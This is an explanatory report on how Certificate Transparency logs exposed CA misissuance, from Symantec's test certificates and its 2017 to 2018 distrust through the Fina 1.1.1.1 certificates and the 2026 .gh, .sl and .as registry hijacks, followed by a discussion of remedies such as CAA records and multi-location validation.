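Five days after the precertificate appeared, Markham (2015) told Mozilla's security mailing list in *Pre-cert misissuance* that Symantec had dismissed employees. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public record of the affair, gives the number as three. Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, five organisations including Google and the browser maker Opera. Opera learned of the certificates for opera.com only the week after Google's discovery.

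Symantec's count was far too low. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Google passed its results to other root programs on 6 October. On 12 October, after another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Symantec kept revising its documents, and by 13 October its "final report" was in its third version. That day, a participant in a Mozilla discussion opened by Kathleen Wilson (2015) pointed out that two links were already dead because Symantec had replaced the files.

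Most of these certificates posed little danger because they were for domains that did not exist, and so could not be used to impersonate an existing site. The Baseline Requirements, the industry rules set by a group of CAs and browser makers called the CA/Browser Forum, had allowed ordinary certificates of this kind until April 2014. The certificates for real domains were more serious, but an attacker would also have needed their private keys. Symantec said the keys had never left its test laboratory, but Mozilla noted that Symantec's employees would have had access to them.

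The larger worry was how long the practice had lasted. Symantec later told Mozilla that it had issued test certificates for other people's domains since January 2009, using a tool built in 2006. The practice had continued despite annual audits.

Sleevi argued that Google might have detected the problem sooner if Symantec had logged its ordinary certificates too. Google therefore required Symantec to log everything it issued from 1 June 2016. It also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed certificates that Google found easily, and demanded an outside security audit. The auditor had to check that employees could not have used the test tool to get certificates whose keys they controlled, and that nobody could have tampered with Symantec's internal records.

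### Ayer's search and the Korean partner

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer of SSLMate posted what he had found by searching the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and "example". He told SearchSecurity (*Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*) that Symantec had improperly issued 108 of them over the previous six months. Nine contained domain names that nobody had validated, among them example.com and test1.com through test9.com. The other 99 contained an unvalidated company name.

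Symantec's own count, which went back to 2010, was 127 certificates. According to the company's account in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), all 127 came from CrossCert, a Korean partner that Symantec had authorised to check applicants and issue certificates. CrossCert's staff had made them for tests. Symantec's software had flagged the requests as suspicious, but CrossCert's managers had authorised their staff to override the warnings. Symantec withdrew CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's post, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

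Nobody could have learned of CrossCert's role from the logs, because certificates approved by a partner carried the name of a Symantec intermediate and did not show who had done the checking. Searching for suspicious words also finds many properly issued certificates. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert ran a similar search after Ayer's post and circulated a list of 663 test certificates from various CAs. Ten minutes later, in *Test Certificates*, Rowley (2017) told recipients to ignore it because it included certificates labelled "For testing purpose only", which the rules allow. Only some certificates from Verizon, in a separate list, had been issued improperly.

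Symantec's supervision of its partners looked worse with each round of questions. It had relied on outside auditors, and CrossCert's auditor had given a clean report for the year to June 2016. Medin pointed out that all 127 certificates fell before or after the relevant audits, so the auditor could not have seen them. But Symantec then found that the auditor had left some of CrossCert's issuing CAs out of the sample to save money and did not disclose this in its report. Records of CrossCert's checks on applicants were also incomplete.

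Three other partners, in Mexico, Brazil and Argentina, had the same power to issue certificates. According to Mozilla, an unlicensed auditor examined the Mexican firm, Certsuperior, until 2016. A licensed auditor then found untrained staff, an insecure network and people who had access to issuance but should not have. The Argentine firm, Certisur, had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.

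### The dispute over 30,000 certificates

On 23 March 2017 Ryan Sleevi announced that the Chrome team no longer had confidence in Symantec. He wrote that an initial set of 127 misissued certificates had grown to at least 30,000. The next day Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading". It said that only 127 certificates had been identified as misissued and that they had harmed no consumer. It also complained that Google had singled it out although the incident involved several CAs. The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces both statements.

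The two companies were counting different things. In April Symantec gave Mozilla the number of active certificates that relied on each partner's checks: 10,603 for CrossCert, 13,521 for Certisign in Brazil, 4,430 for Certsuperior and 2,935 for Certisur. These total 31,489, close to Google's figure. Google's complaint was that Symantec could not show that these certificates were right, though Google had not shown that each one was wrong.

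By April, Symantec had checked 4,316 Certsuperior certificates and found errors in 228, or 5.3%. These included misspelt company names, an outdated name for Mexico City, and information that the paperwork did not support. If all four partners had made errors at that rate, about 1,700 of their certificates would have been faulty. This rough estimate may be high because Mozilla thought Certsuperior's audit especially bad. Symantec also had to rely on the partners' own records for all but CrossCert. On this evidence, the count of 127 faulty certificates was too low, while 30,000 was the number in doubt.

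The companies also disagreed about what to do with the doubtful certificates. The Baseline Requirements oblige a CA to revoke a certificate once it learns that the certificate was not issued according to the rules. Medin answered that revocation disrupts customers and should be reserved for clear security risks, so Symantec would recheck the partners' certificates instead. Sleevi asked whether Symantec believed that it did not have to follow rules it disagreed with. Gervase Markham, who led the inquiry for Mozilla, thought the question was fair, but he credited Symantec with responding swiftly by closing the whole partner program.

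### What came from the logs

The logs started both inquiries, but much of the case against Symantec came from elsewhere:

| Finding | How it came to light |
| --- | --- |
| The google.com precertificate | Google saw it in the logs |
| More test certificates than the 23 first reported | Google searched the logs |
| The full count of test certificates in 2015 | Symantec audited itself again after Google's search |
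| Certificates for "test" companies and domains in 2017 | Ayer searched the logs |
| CrossCert's role and its overriding of warnings | Symantec questioned CrossCert and read its records |
| Missing, narrow or bad audits of partners | Symantec's investigation, and Mozilla's reading of audit reports |
| Browser trust for the US government's own certificate system | Eric Mill drew Symantec's attention to it |

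The last of these arose because Symantec had signed an intermediate certificate for a US government CA. Browsers therefore trusted certificates from the government's entire system, parts of which had no audit. Symantec seems not to have realised this until February 2016, and then let the intermediate expire in July instead of revoking it. Symantec had also given the Italian bank UniCredit an unrestricted intermediate. UniCredit repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules, failed to produce an acceptable audit, and issued another certificate in October 2016 after Symantec had told it to stop.

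Investigators sometimes combined the two kinds of evidence. In April 2017 Sleevi noticed that one of Symantec's audit reports named two intermediates that Symantec had not disclosed to Mozilla. Rob Stradling, who worked for the rival CA Comodo, collected the web addresses of issuers' certificates from every certificate in crt.sh, a website for searching the logs. He downloaded the certificates at those addresses and added the missing ones to the logs, including the two intermediates.

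### From a finding to a sanction

A sanction begins with a report, which anyone may send. Under the Baseline Requirements, the CA must start investigating within 24 hours. Symantec posted its explanations to Mozilla's public bug tracker, where outsiders could question them. Mozilla then listed the alleged failures, with Symantec's response to each and Mozilla's conclusion.

Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, rated six of these failures as major and seven as less serious. The inquiries into two of the major ones, the test certificates and CrossCert, had begun with the logs. Markham struck three allegations from the list because he saw no evidence that anything was wrong. Sleevi objected to one removal, citing the audit documents, and four days later Markham put the allegation back.

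Each root program decides for itself how to penalize a certificate authority, and it can act before an investigation is finished. Google had published its proposal in March, before Mozilla's list was complete. Under the proposal, Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less, gradually stop trusting existing ones, and withdraw the special display for Symantec's Extended Validation certificates for at least a year.

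Symantec made a counter-proposal on 26 April. It offered an outside audit of every active Extended Validation certificate and of its work on the partners' certificates, followed by quarterly audits until four in a row were clean. It would also recheck domain control after nine months for certificates that lasted longer than that. One participant in the discussion replied that more audits and a promise to do better could not be enough, because audits had failed to reveal the trouble with the partners.

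#### A CA too widely used to remove at once

Mozilla had removed DigiNotar within days, but removing Symantec risked wider disruption. By its own account, Symantec secured more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions. Its brands had issued only about 8% of the certificates valid in July 2017, calculated from figures in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018). But its customers included large banks, retailers, hospitals and government agencies, and Symantec said that many of them were forbidden to speak publicly about their security.

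These customers used the certificates for more than websites. Some had built devices and phone apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, so changing to another CA would mean rewriting the software. Some did not know everything that depended on the certificates, and thought planning a move could take months or even years. Richard Wang of WoSign, a Chinese CA that browsers had begun to distrust the previous October, backed Symantec's proposal. His company was still replacing its customers' certificates after six months.

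The participant who had dismissed the audits thought this argument was partly mistaken. A browser that removes a root changes only its own list, so a payment terminal with a separate list can keep accepting the old certificates, which in effect become a private system. The difficulty arises when a server has to work with both new browsers and old devices. He suggested letting Symantec create new roots so that browsers could drop the old ones, along with any unknown problems they carried.

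The final plan was similar but did not leave issuance to Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), independently operated partners would issue the new certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own systems. Google gave its final dates on 27 July. Markham (2017) asked Mozilla's community whether Firefox should move earlier. The first browser to reject a certificate seems broken to its users, and Markham warned that Mozilla would be taking the lead on this compatibility risk if it moved before Chrome.

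Mozilla adopted a matching timetable. Firefox would show warnings to web developers from January 2018, reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 from May, and remove the roots in October. Chrome took the last two steps in versions 66 and 70, rolling out the second to users in stages, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. The oldest certificates went first because Google considered them the most at risk. Symantec had been required to log every certificate only since 1 June 2016, so there was no complete public record of earlier ones.

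In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, and the sale closed at the end of October. Chrome finished removing trust in Symantec's certificates in October 2018, a little over three years after the google.com precertificate.

### WoSign's false dates and later removals

The main complaint against WoSign in 2016 was that it had backdated certificates. From January of that year, CAs could no longer issue certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function. WoSign and StartCom, a CA it had secretly bought, issued some anyway and dated them 2015. Older complaints included a 2015 incident, recorded by SSLMate, in which a researcher exploited a weak check at WoSign to get a certificate for a university's domain. In October 2016 Mozilla announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from both companies.

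Logs provide good evidence of backdating because a CA cannot choose the time in an SCT. The CA has to obtain an embedded SCT before signing the certificate, so a certificate dated December that contains an SCT from January must have been signed in January or later. A certificate that first appears in a log months after its stated date is only suspicious, since anyone may submit an old certificate late.

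Browser makers now use the same property to remove CAs with less disruption. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large commercial CA, after a series of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired, but rejected those whose earliest SCT came after a cut-off in November. Entrust could not avoid this by backdating certificates. In 2025 Google applied the same method to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again for poor compliance. eMudhra's exit in 2026 had a more urgent cause, the exposure of its signing keys.

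### Did logging improve the conduct of CAs?

Kumar and colleagues provide the best-known figures on this question. They wrote a program called ZLint that tests certificates against 220 technical rules and recommendations, and ran it on a collection of 240 million certificates from the logs and from scans of the internet. An earlier draft, also titled *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, adds separate rates for Symantec and for all CAs except Let's Encrypt. The table gives the share of each year's certificates that broke at least one binding rule:

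| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Error rate | Without Let's Encrypt | Symantec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% | not given | not given |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
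| 2017, to July | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The timing does not support crediting the logs for the fall from 12.4% to 0.02%. The rate had dropped to 2.9% by 2014, before Chrome required logging for any certificate, and Chrome did not require it for all certificates until after the data end. The Baseline Requirements are a likelier cause of the early improvement, since they gave CAs a common set of rules. Fixing single mistakes also helped. GoDaddy had more faulty certificates still valid in 2017 than any other CA, and 95% of them came from one mistake that it corrected in 2013.

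Much of the later fall in the error rate comes from the arrival of Let's Encrypt, which had 37 million valid certificates in July 2017, 13 of them with errors. Excluding Let's Encrypt, the rate was 0.2% in both 2016 and 2017. CAs also issued almost as many faulty certificates in the first seven months of 2017 as in all of 2016.

Symantec provides a more direct test of whether logging makes a company more careful, because it had to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Its error rate was higher in 2017 than in 2015, so the figures do not suggest that logging helped, though this is weak evidence from one company with many other problems.

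ZLint also can't tell whether the CA checked who controlled the domain. It tests only whether a certificate has the required fields in the right format, so a forged certificate for google.com could pass every test. The researchers suggest that formatting errors may still be a sign of more serious problems. Among the 16 issuers with more than 100,000 certificates, those with high error rates were more likely to have lost browsers' trust (a correlation of 0.71). But several of those issuers were brands of Symantec or WoSign. When the researchers grouped brands by owner, the correlation fell to 0.58, and that figure depends on just two companies that browsers had punished.

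The study gives stronger evidence that logs help find careless CAs than that they help reform them. Nearly half of the 618 issuing organisations had errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Most of these organisations were small, and participants on Mozilla's mailing list hardly discussed them, although anyone could have run the same tests. Outside checkers also make mistakes. Because of bugs in the checking software, *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* wrongly reported high error rates for several CAs, including the German company D-Trust. An erratum later withdrew those figures.

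## Unauthorized certificates that were logged but noticed late

Google announced its discovery of the google.com precertificate four days after Thawte signed it in 2015. Google had designed the logs and had people reading them, advantages few other domain owners have. In the three incidents below, CAs put unauthorized certificates in the public logs, where anyone could look them up. Somebody acted on them within two days in the fastest case and after eighteen months in the slowest.

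### Jabber.ru, 2023

Jabber.ru, also known as xmpp.ru, is the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open chat protocol. In 2023 it ran on servers in Germany rented from the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode. That October its operator discovered that somebody had been intercepting users' encrypted connections. The main account is *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (2023) by ValdikSS, a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher who worked on the investigation.

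Chat programs connect to Jabber.ru on port 5222, starting unencrypted and then switching to encryption. The attacker routed this traffic through a machine that presented its own certificate for jabber.ru, decrypted what the user sent and passed it on to the real server. The chat programs accepted the certificate because it was valid, one of several that Let's Encrypt had issued to the attacker.

A CA can test whether an applicant controls a domain by asking the server at that domain to return a particular value. Someone who intercepts all of the server's traffic can answer in its place, so the network access that let the attacker read messages was also enough to get a certificate. In *Mitigating MITMs in XMPP*, amolith points out more generally that encrypting the connection is not enough when an attacker controls the server's network.

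The attack was discovered because the attacker failed to replace one of the certificates when it expired. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the operator found no expired certificate on the server itself. The expired certificate appeared only on connections to the one port. ValdikSS found no sign that anyone had broken into the servers or spoofed addresses on the local network, so the interception probably took place on the hosting companies' own networks.

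The investigators confirmed 90 days of interception but believed it could have lasted from 18 April to 19 October, about six months. They told users to assume that everything they sent in that period was compromised.

Nobody has established who carried out the interception. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, written on the day of the disclosure, names the German state as the most likely culprit, perhaps acting with other states, but says the two hosting companies might have complied voluntarily with a request. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, from another XMPP project, mentions law enforcement and a break-in at both companies as possibilities.

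Let's Encrypt logs the certificates it issues, so the attacker's certificates were public the whole time. The interception continued until the attacker forgot to renew a certificate, but the operator could have discovered it in the spring by subscribing to a monitoring service and comparing its alerts with the certificates on the server.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, 2024 to 2025

Cloudflare runs a free service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into addresses for millions of devices. About 60% of the queries arrive unencrypted. For the rest, the device checks the service's certificate before it sends the query. A device needs such a service to look up names, so it first connects to 1.1.1.1 directly, and the certificate has to contain that address. An attacker who held a certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept the connection would see which sites a person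 was looking up and could send that person to false addresses.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists all of them, with the times each became valid and was revoked. The certificates also contained names such as test1.hr and ssltest5, most of which nobody had registered. One gave the holder's name as TEST D.D., a fictional company in Zagreb. Fina could not have checked who controlled an unregistered domain, so it evidently skipped the checks altogether.

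#### Fina's explanation

Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had made an error entering addresses while testing certificate issuance on the live system, and that the certificates had been published in the logs as a result. This explanation seemed to treat publication as part of the mistake, but Cloudflare replied that there is nothing wrong with logging a test certificate. The mistake was signing a certificate for somebody else's address with a key that the public's software trusted.

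Fina issued the twelve certificates on ten different days over eighteen months, so a single mistake is an unlikely explanation. It revoked five of them within 33 minutes, including one after 59 seconds, and four more after 19 to 42 days. On 18 July 2025 it revoked one certificate at 07:01, issued another at 07:05, revoked that at 07:09 and issued a third at 07:13, which stayed valid for 48 days. Somebody at Fina was clearly handling these certificates one by one. Most likely, testers habitually typed 1.1.1.1 as a placeholder, a practice in test environments that Cloudflare says it has complained about at length.

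#### Who was at risk

An attacker would have needed the private key for one of the certificates, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said that the keys never left its systems and that it destroyed them before revoking the certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

Microsoft's root program trusted Fina, so Windows and programs that use the Windows list of CAs, such as the Edge browser, did too. An EU trust list also included Fina. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems had never trusted Fina by default, so their users were safe unless someone had added it by hand.

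One way to intercept traffic is to divert it by announcing false routes between networks, which leaves public traces. Cloudflare searched the history of route announcements for 1.1.1.1 and found none that suggested an attack. It has no evidence of misuse, but it could not rule out interception by somebody already on the path between a user and its servers, because it would not see that happen.

#### An outsider's report

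A post about the certificates appeared on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, two people reported them through Cloudflare's channel for security researchers, but staff misjudged both reports and did not pass them on. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang posted to Mozilla's security mailing list about three certificates that were still valid (Zhang, 2025, *Incident Report*). Cloudflare's staff saw a report on a public mailing list that day and answered within about half an hour.

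The problem had been public for eighteen months, but it was under control less than a day after Cloudflare's engineers noticed it. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 and notified Fina, Microsoft and the EU body a few minutes later. Its first search of the logs found nine of the twelve certificates. Microsoft said at 21:27 that it was blocking them, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

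Other readers of the mailing list also searched for Fina's certificates. By the following evening they had found one for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle, several for private addresses that exist only inside a company's own network, and others for names containing spaces or an underscore. One participant, Wayne, warned that a complete list of Fina's errors would take a while. Ben Wilson of Mozilla pointed out that Fina had never been in Mozilla's root program, but he encouraged Fina to file a report. Mozilla therefore had no trust to withdraw, even though its list is where people usually discuss faulty CAs.

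#### Why Cloudflare missed them

Cloudflare missed a certificate even though it runs public logs and a monitor that emails customers when a CA issues a certificate for their domains. It gives three reasons for the failure. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates that contain network addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had not set up enough filtering to find suspicious certificates, and it has too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It had also left alerts switched off for some of its domains because they were so noisy.

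Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky because Fina's certificates would have worked in most of the software that sends encrypted queries to 1.1.1.1 even if Fina had not logged them. Unlike browsers, that software does not require SCTs. Cloudflare has called on the operators of root programs to require logging from every CA they trust, and is working on checks for programs other than browsers.

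### Three hijacked registries, September 2026

In September 2026 attackers took over the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and used them to get certificates for Google's domains from CAs that had followed all the rules.

Each country's domain ending, such as .gh, has a registry, an organisation that records which name servers answer for each domain under that ending. When somebody looks up google.com.gh, the registry's records lead to Google's name servers, which supply the address. An attacker who can change those records can send the query to their own name servers and answer it however they like.

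A CA also accepts those answers. Google describes the usual procedure in a post on its security blog. The CA gives the applicant a random value to put somewhere that only the domain's owner should be able to change, often a DNS record, and then looks it up. An attacker who controls the name servers can add the value and pass the check. The CA has then confirmed that the applicant controls the domain at that moment, which is all the rules require. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), published on 6 October, therefore found no fault with the CAs.

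Mozilla had drawn the same distinction in an earlier case, when attackers compromised the registry for .tg, Togo's top-level domain, and obtained a certificate for google.tg. In the bug report, a participant changed "misissued" to "attacker-controlled" throughout, because the CA, Sectigo, had checked control of the domain as it should. The report's title became *Add attacker-controlled google.tg certificates to OneCRL*. The .tg registry had suffered a similar compromise in 2017.

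#### Twelve certificates for Google and YouTube

Google did not name the affected domains, but they could be identified from the logs. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026), from a security publication unrelated to the discussion site, identified twelve certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains. Let's Encrypt had issued eleven of them and ZeroSSL one. They stood out because every other certificate the reporters found for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as, going back to at least 10 September, came from Google's own CA. A Let's Encrypt employee confirmed that the organization had issued and revoked certificates for Google and YouTube names. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, from a German newsletter that examined the logs separately, gives the same dates.

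| Registry | Certificates found | First logged | Revoked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .gh | 2 | 22 September, 11:03 to 11:59 | 26 September, 02:41 |
| .sl | 6 | 25 September, 04:36 to 06:07 | One on 26 September, 14:56; five on 1 October, 19:36 |
| .as | 4 | 27 September, 03:33 to 04:37 | 1 October, 19:18 |

For each registry, all the attackers' certificates in the table entered the logs within about an hour and a half, but revocation took between a day and a half and almost a week.

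Somebody had noticed by 26 September, since Let's Encrypt revoked the two .gh certificates early that morning. About 25 hours later, Let's Encrypt issued a certificate for google.as to the attackers, who had moved on to the next registry. The delay in revoking one of the .sl certificates is harder to explain. ZeroSSL revoked its certificate for google.com.sl on 26 September, but a Let's Encrypt certificate for the same domain, logged in the same minute, stayed valid for another five days. Anyone who had searched the logs for google.com.sl when ZeroSSL revoked its certificate should have found the other one.

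It is unclear who asked for the early revocations. They took place on Saturday 26 September, apparently before Google knew of the hijacks, since it wrote on Tuesday 6 October that it had learned of them the week before. Google has not explained how the attackers got into the registries or whether they used any of the certificates to impersonate a site.

#### The search for other victims

Chrome added the certificates for Google's domains to its built-in block list. Its engineers then searched the logs for other affected organisations. They found certificates for several leading global brands and widely used online services, according to *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026). Chrome blocked these certificates too, and Google contacted the organisations where it could.

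An outsider cannot normally tell whether a company ordered a given certificate. A registry hijack makes this easier because it narrows the search to one top-level domain and a short period. For example, a certificate for a famous brand's .sl domain is suspicious if it was issued in the early hours of 25 September by a CA that the brand does not otherwise use, even if the brand has said nothing. The search still depends on knowing when each hijack began and ended, and it works best for owners who order certificates in a regular pattern. A fraudulent Let's Encrypt certificate would not stand out if it were for a small firm in Freetown that had always used Let's Encrypt. *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google said it could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain.

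The Australian publication iTnews later compared the logs with Chrome's block list and counted 32 unauthorized certificates. According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, nobody has independently reproduced that number. Cloudflare's CA issued one of the 32, for a domain associated with another large technology company.

Researchers have also used the logs to find hijacks long after they happened. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* combined four years of certificate logs with records of past DNS answers and scans of the internet, and looked for domains with brief changes in behaviour consistent with a hijack. The study started from a series of attacks on foreign governments' websites that led the US Department of Homeland Security to issue an emergency warning in 2019. In such attacks, hijackers divert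 traffic so they can collect passwords when people log in.

### Why the delays were so long

The table below shows the time from the first unauthorized certificate to the first sign that somebody had noticed. For the registries, that sign is a revocation, so somebody may have noticed earlier.

| Incident | First certificate | First sign of discovery | Delay | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
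| Jabber.ru | Possibly 18 April 2023 | October 2023 | At least 90 days, perhaps six months | The attacker let a certificate expire |
| Fina | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | Outsiders noticed the certificates |
| .gh | 22 September 2026 | 26 September 2026 | At most 3.7 days | Not disclosed |
| .sl | 25 September 2026 | 26 September 2026 | At most 1.5 days | Not disclosed |
| .as | 27 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | At most 4.7 days | Not disclosed |

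Even the shortest of these delays could be too long, because stealing passwords does not take days. The hijackers had their certificates within 90 minutes of starting to attack a registry. The Fina delay looks the worst but probably did the least harm, since there is no sign that anyone outside Fina ever held the keys.

Forged certificates are hard to spot because, as Langley pointed out in 2011, usually only a domain's owner can tell them from genuine ones. Fina's certificates were an exception. Outsiders could recognise them because 1.1.1.1 is famous and a Croatian test company plainly has no claim to it, but it still took a year and a half before anyone reported them.

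Many domain owners never check the logs. The few people running a chat service may not know that monitoring exists, and a large company may watch its main domain but forget the dozens of country domains it registered only to keep others from having them. Mascellino reports that Google now advises owners to watch all their domains, including unused ones. An unused domain is useful to an attacker because people trust the name and employees are less likely to notice when it starts behaving oddly.

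Those who do check the logs can get too many routine alerts. Suppose a company has 5,000 certificates and replaces each one every 60 days. A monitor that reports every new certificate will send the company about 83 alerts a day, nearly all of them for certificates that its own staff or software ordered. People soon stop reading them. A better system reports only the certificates missing from the company's own records, but this requires complete records, which are hard to keep when departments and suppliers order certificates on their own.

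The problem is worse when the attacker uses the same CA as the victim. A site with certificates from Let's Encrypt expects a new one every couple of months, so an unauthorized one looks like an early renewal. The owner has to compare the public key in the certificate with the keys on their own servers. Google had an advantage in 2026 because it runs its own CA, so any certificate from Let's Encrypt for one of its names was immediately suspect.

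#### How reliable are the monitors?

An owner who relies on a monitoring service also needs it to report every certificate logged for their site. Li, Lin and colleagues were the first to study systematically whether monitors do this, in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019). They tested the five services that then offered a search of the logs: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, and monitors run by Google and Facebook. On 27 October 2018 they searched all five for the certificates of 6,000 websites, the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 picked at random from the top million. The searches covered about three million certificates.

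None of the five returned a complete set for all of the websites in either the popular or the less popular group. For some domains, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. Browsers could therefore have accepted a forged certificate that was in the public logs but missing from the results its victim saw.

A monitoring service can miss a certificate in several ways. If it leaves out a log, it misses the certificates that appear only there. It can also misread a certificate or fail to match it to the right customers. Someone who asks about example.com should also hear about a certificate for mail.example.com or *.example.com, whether the log contains the precertificate, the final certificate or both. Cloudflare had a matching failure in 2025, when certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in the logs but its system did not recognise an IP address as something to send an alert about.

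Li and colleagues also examined whether owners could read the logs themselves instead of using these services. They calculated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. The 50 logs in normal use already took up more than 15 terabytes. They concluded that reading the logs directly was impractical for ordinary owners. It is even less practical now, since the logs hold more than forty times as many entries as in 2018.

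The study describes the services as they were in 2018, and their software and the logs have changed a lot since. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer only a rough check on how the services perform now. Cloudflare's first search in September 2025 found nine of Fina's twelve certificates. In 2026 The Hacker News searched for Google's names with two services, ctlogs.dev and Cert Spotter, and its dates agree with Domain Brief's. This suggests that the services work well for a famous name once somebody knows what to search for, which is a much easier test than alerting an owner who suspects nothing.

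### Remedies and their limits

Better monitoring would shorten these delays, but the forger would still have a working certificate in the meantime. Several other measures aim to stop the CA from issuing it at all.

#### Naming the CAs that may issue

A domain owner can publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, a DNS entry that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Every CA must check for this record before issuing a certificate and refuse if the record does not list it. A strict record for a Google domain lists only pki.goog, the identifier for Google's own CA. Attackers obtained a certificate for google.tg from Sectigo, which had checked for a CAA record and found none.

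The list does little to stop an attacker who applies to a CA on it, so an extended form of the record also names the owner's account at the CA. Let's Encrypt and many other CAs issue certificates automatically through a protocol called ACME, in which each customer has an account with its own key. If the record names one account, the CA must refuse requests from any other.

An account-bound record might well have protected Jabber.ru. The attacker passed Let's Encrypt's check by intercepting traffic to the chat servers. To get around the record, they would also have had to falsify the DNS answers that Let's Encrypt received. They could have done so if the service's name servers were on the same intercepted networks, but otherwise they would have needed a second attack.

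CAA records would not have prevented Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, because they apply to domain names and 1.1.1.1 is an IP address. CAA also relies on the CA to check the record, so a CA that skips its checks, or an intruder who uses its key, can ignore it.

CAA also cannot stop a registry hijack in progress, because the attacker controls the DNS answers and can remove or replace the record. It helps again once the owner has regained control. An applicant who has passed a CA's domain check once can get more certificates for that domain without a new check, so the attackers could have kept getting certificates for google.sl after Google had its domain back. A strict CAA record blocks this because the CA has to consult it before issuing each certificate.

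*Hackers hijack .gh registries* (2026), a Ghanaian news site's reprint of an article from The Hacker News, reports that the industry's Baseline Requirements let a CA reuse an old check for up to 200 days. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 10 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already stops reusing checks after 30 days and plans to cut this to 7 hours by 2028. On 7 October, all seven of the Google and YouTube domains had strict CAA records.

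Google also wants certificates to expire sooner. This would limit the damage from a forgery that nobody notices, and it is one of the few remedies that do not depend on anyone reading the logs. But owners would renew more often, so their monitors would send more alerts.

#### Checking from several places

When a CA tests whether an applicant controls a domain, its request travels across many networks to reach the domain's server. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and BGP was designed on the assumption that these announcements are true. If an attacker's network falsely announces a smaller block that contains the server's address, other networks will prefer that route because it is more specific. The CA's request then goes to the attacker, who answers it and receives a certificate.

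In 2018 *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* showed that this worked in practice. The researchers used such attacks to get certificates from Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign, the five largest CAs at the time. They also studied the domains behind 1.8 million certificates from Google's logs and found that 72% were vulnerable because their servers sat in address blocks that an attacker could divide. Networks generally ignore announcements for blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so the attack generally works only against servers in blocks of more than 256.

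A CA can counter this by repeating its test from several places on the internet and comparing the answers. A false route often spreads to only part of the internet, so a CA that tests from different continents has a good chance of getting at least one correct answer. The study was a major factor in Let's Encrypt's decision to start doing this, and the Baseline Requirements now require it of all CAs.

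Multi-location checks would not have prevented any of the three incidents in this section. At Jabber.ru, the interception happened next to the servers, where the paths from all of the CA's observers meet. In the registry hijacks, the false records were at the official source, so everyone received the same false answer. Fina did not check at all. Multi-location checks are effective against attackers in the middle of the network, which may be one reason the successful attacks came from either end of it.

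Google reports that CAs will also have to stop using some of the weakest checks, which rely on contact details from public registration records or on emails to a domain's listed contact. This will prevent the kind of trick Mike Zusman used to get a certificate for live.com in 2008, but an attacker who controls the DNS can pass the stronger checks too.

#### Signed DNS records

DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the domain name system, lets domain owners sign their DNS records. The registry above the domain publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key, which software looking up the domain can use to reject answers without a valid signature. Ballot SC-085v2, a recent change to the CAs' rules, requires CAs to check these signatures where they exist.

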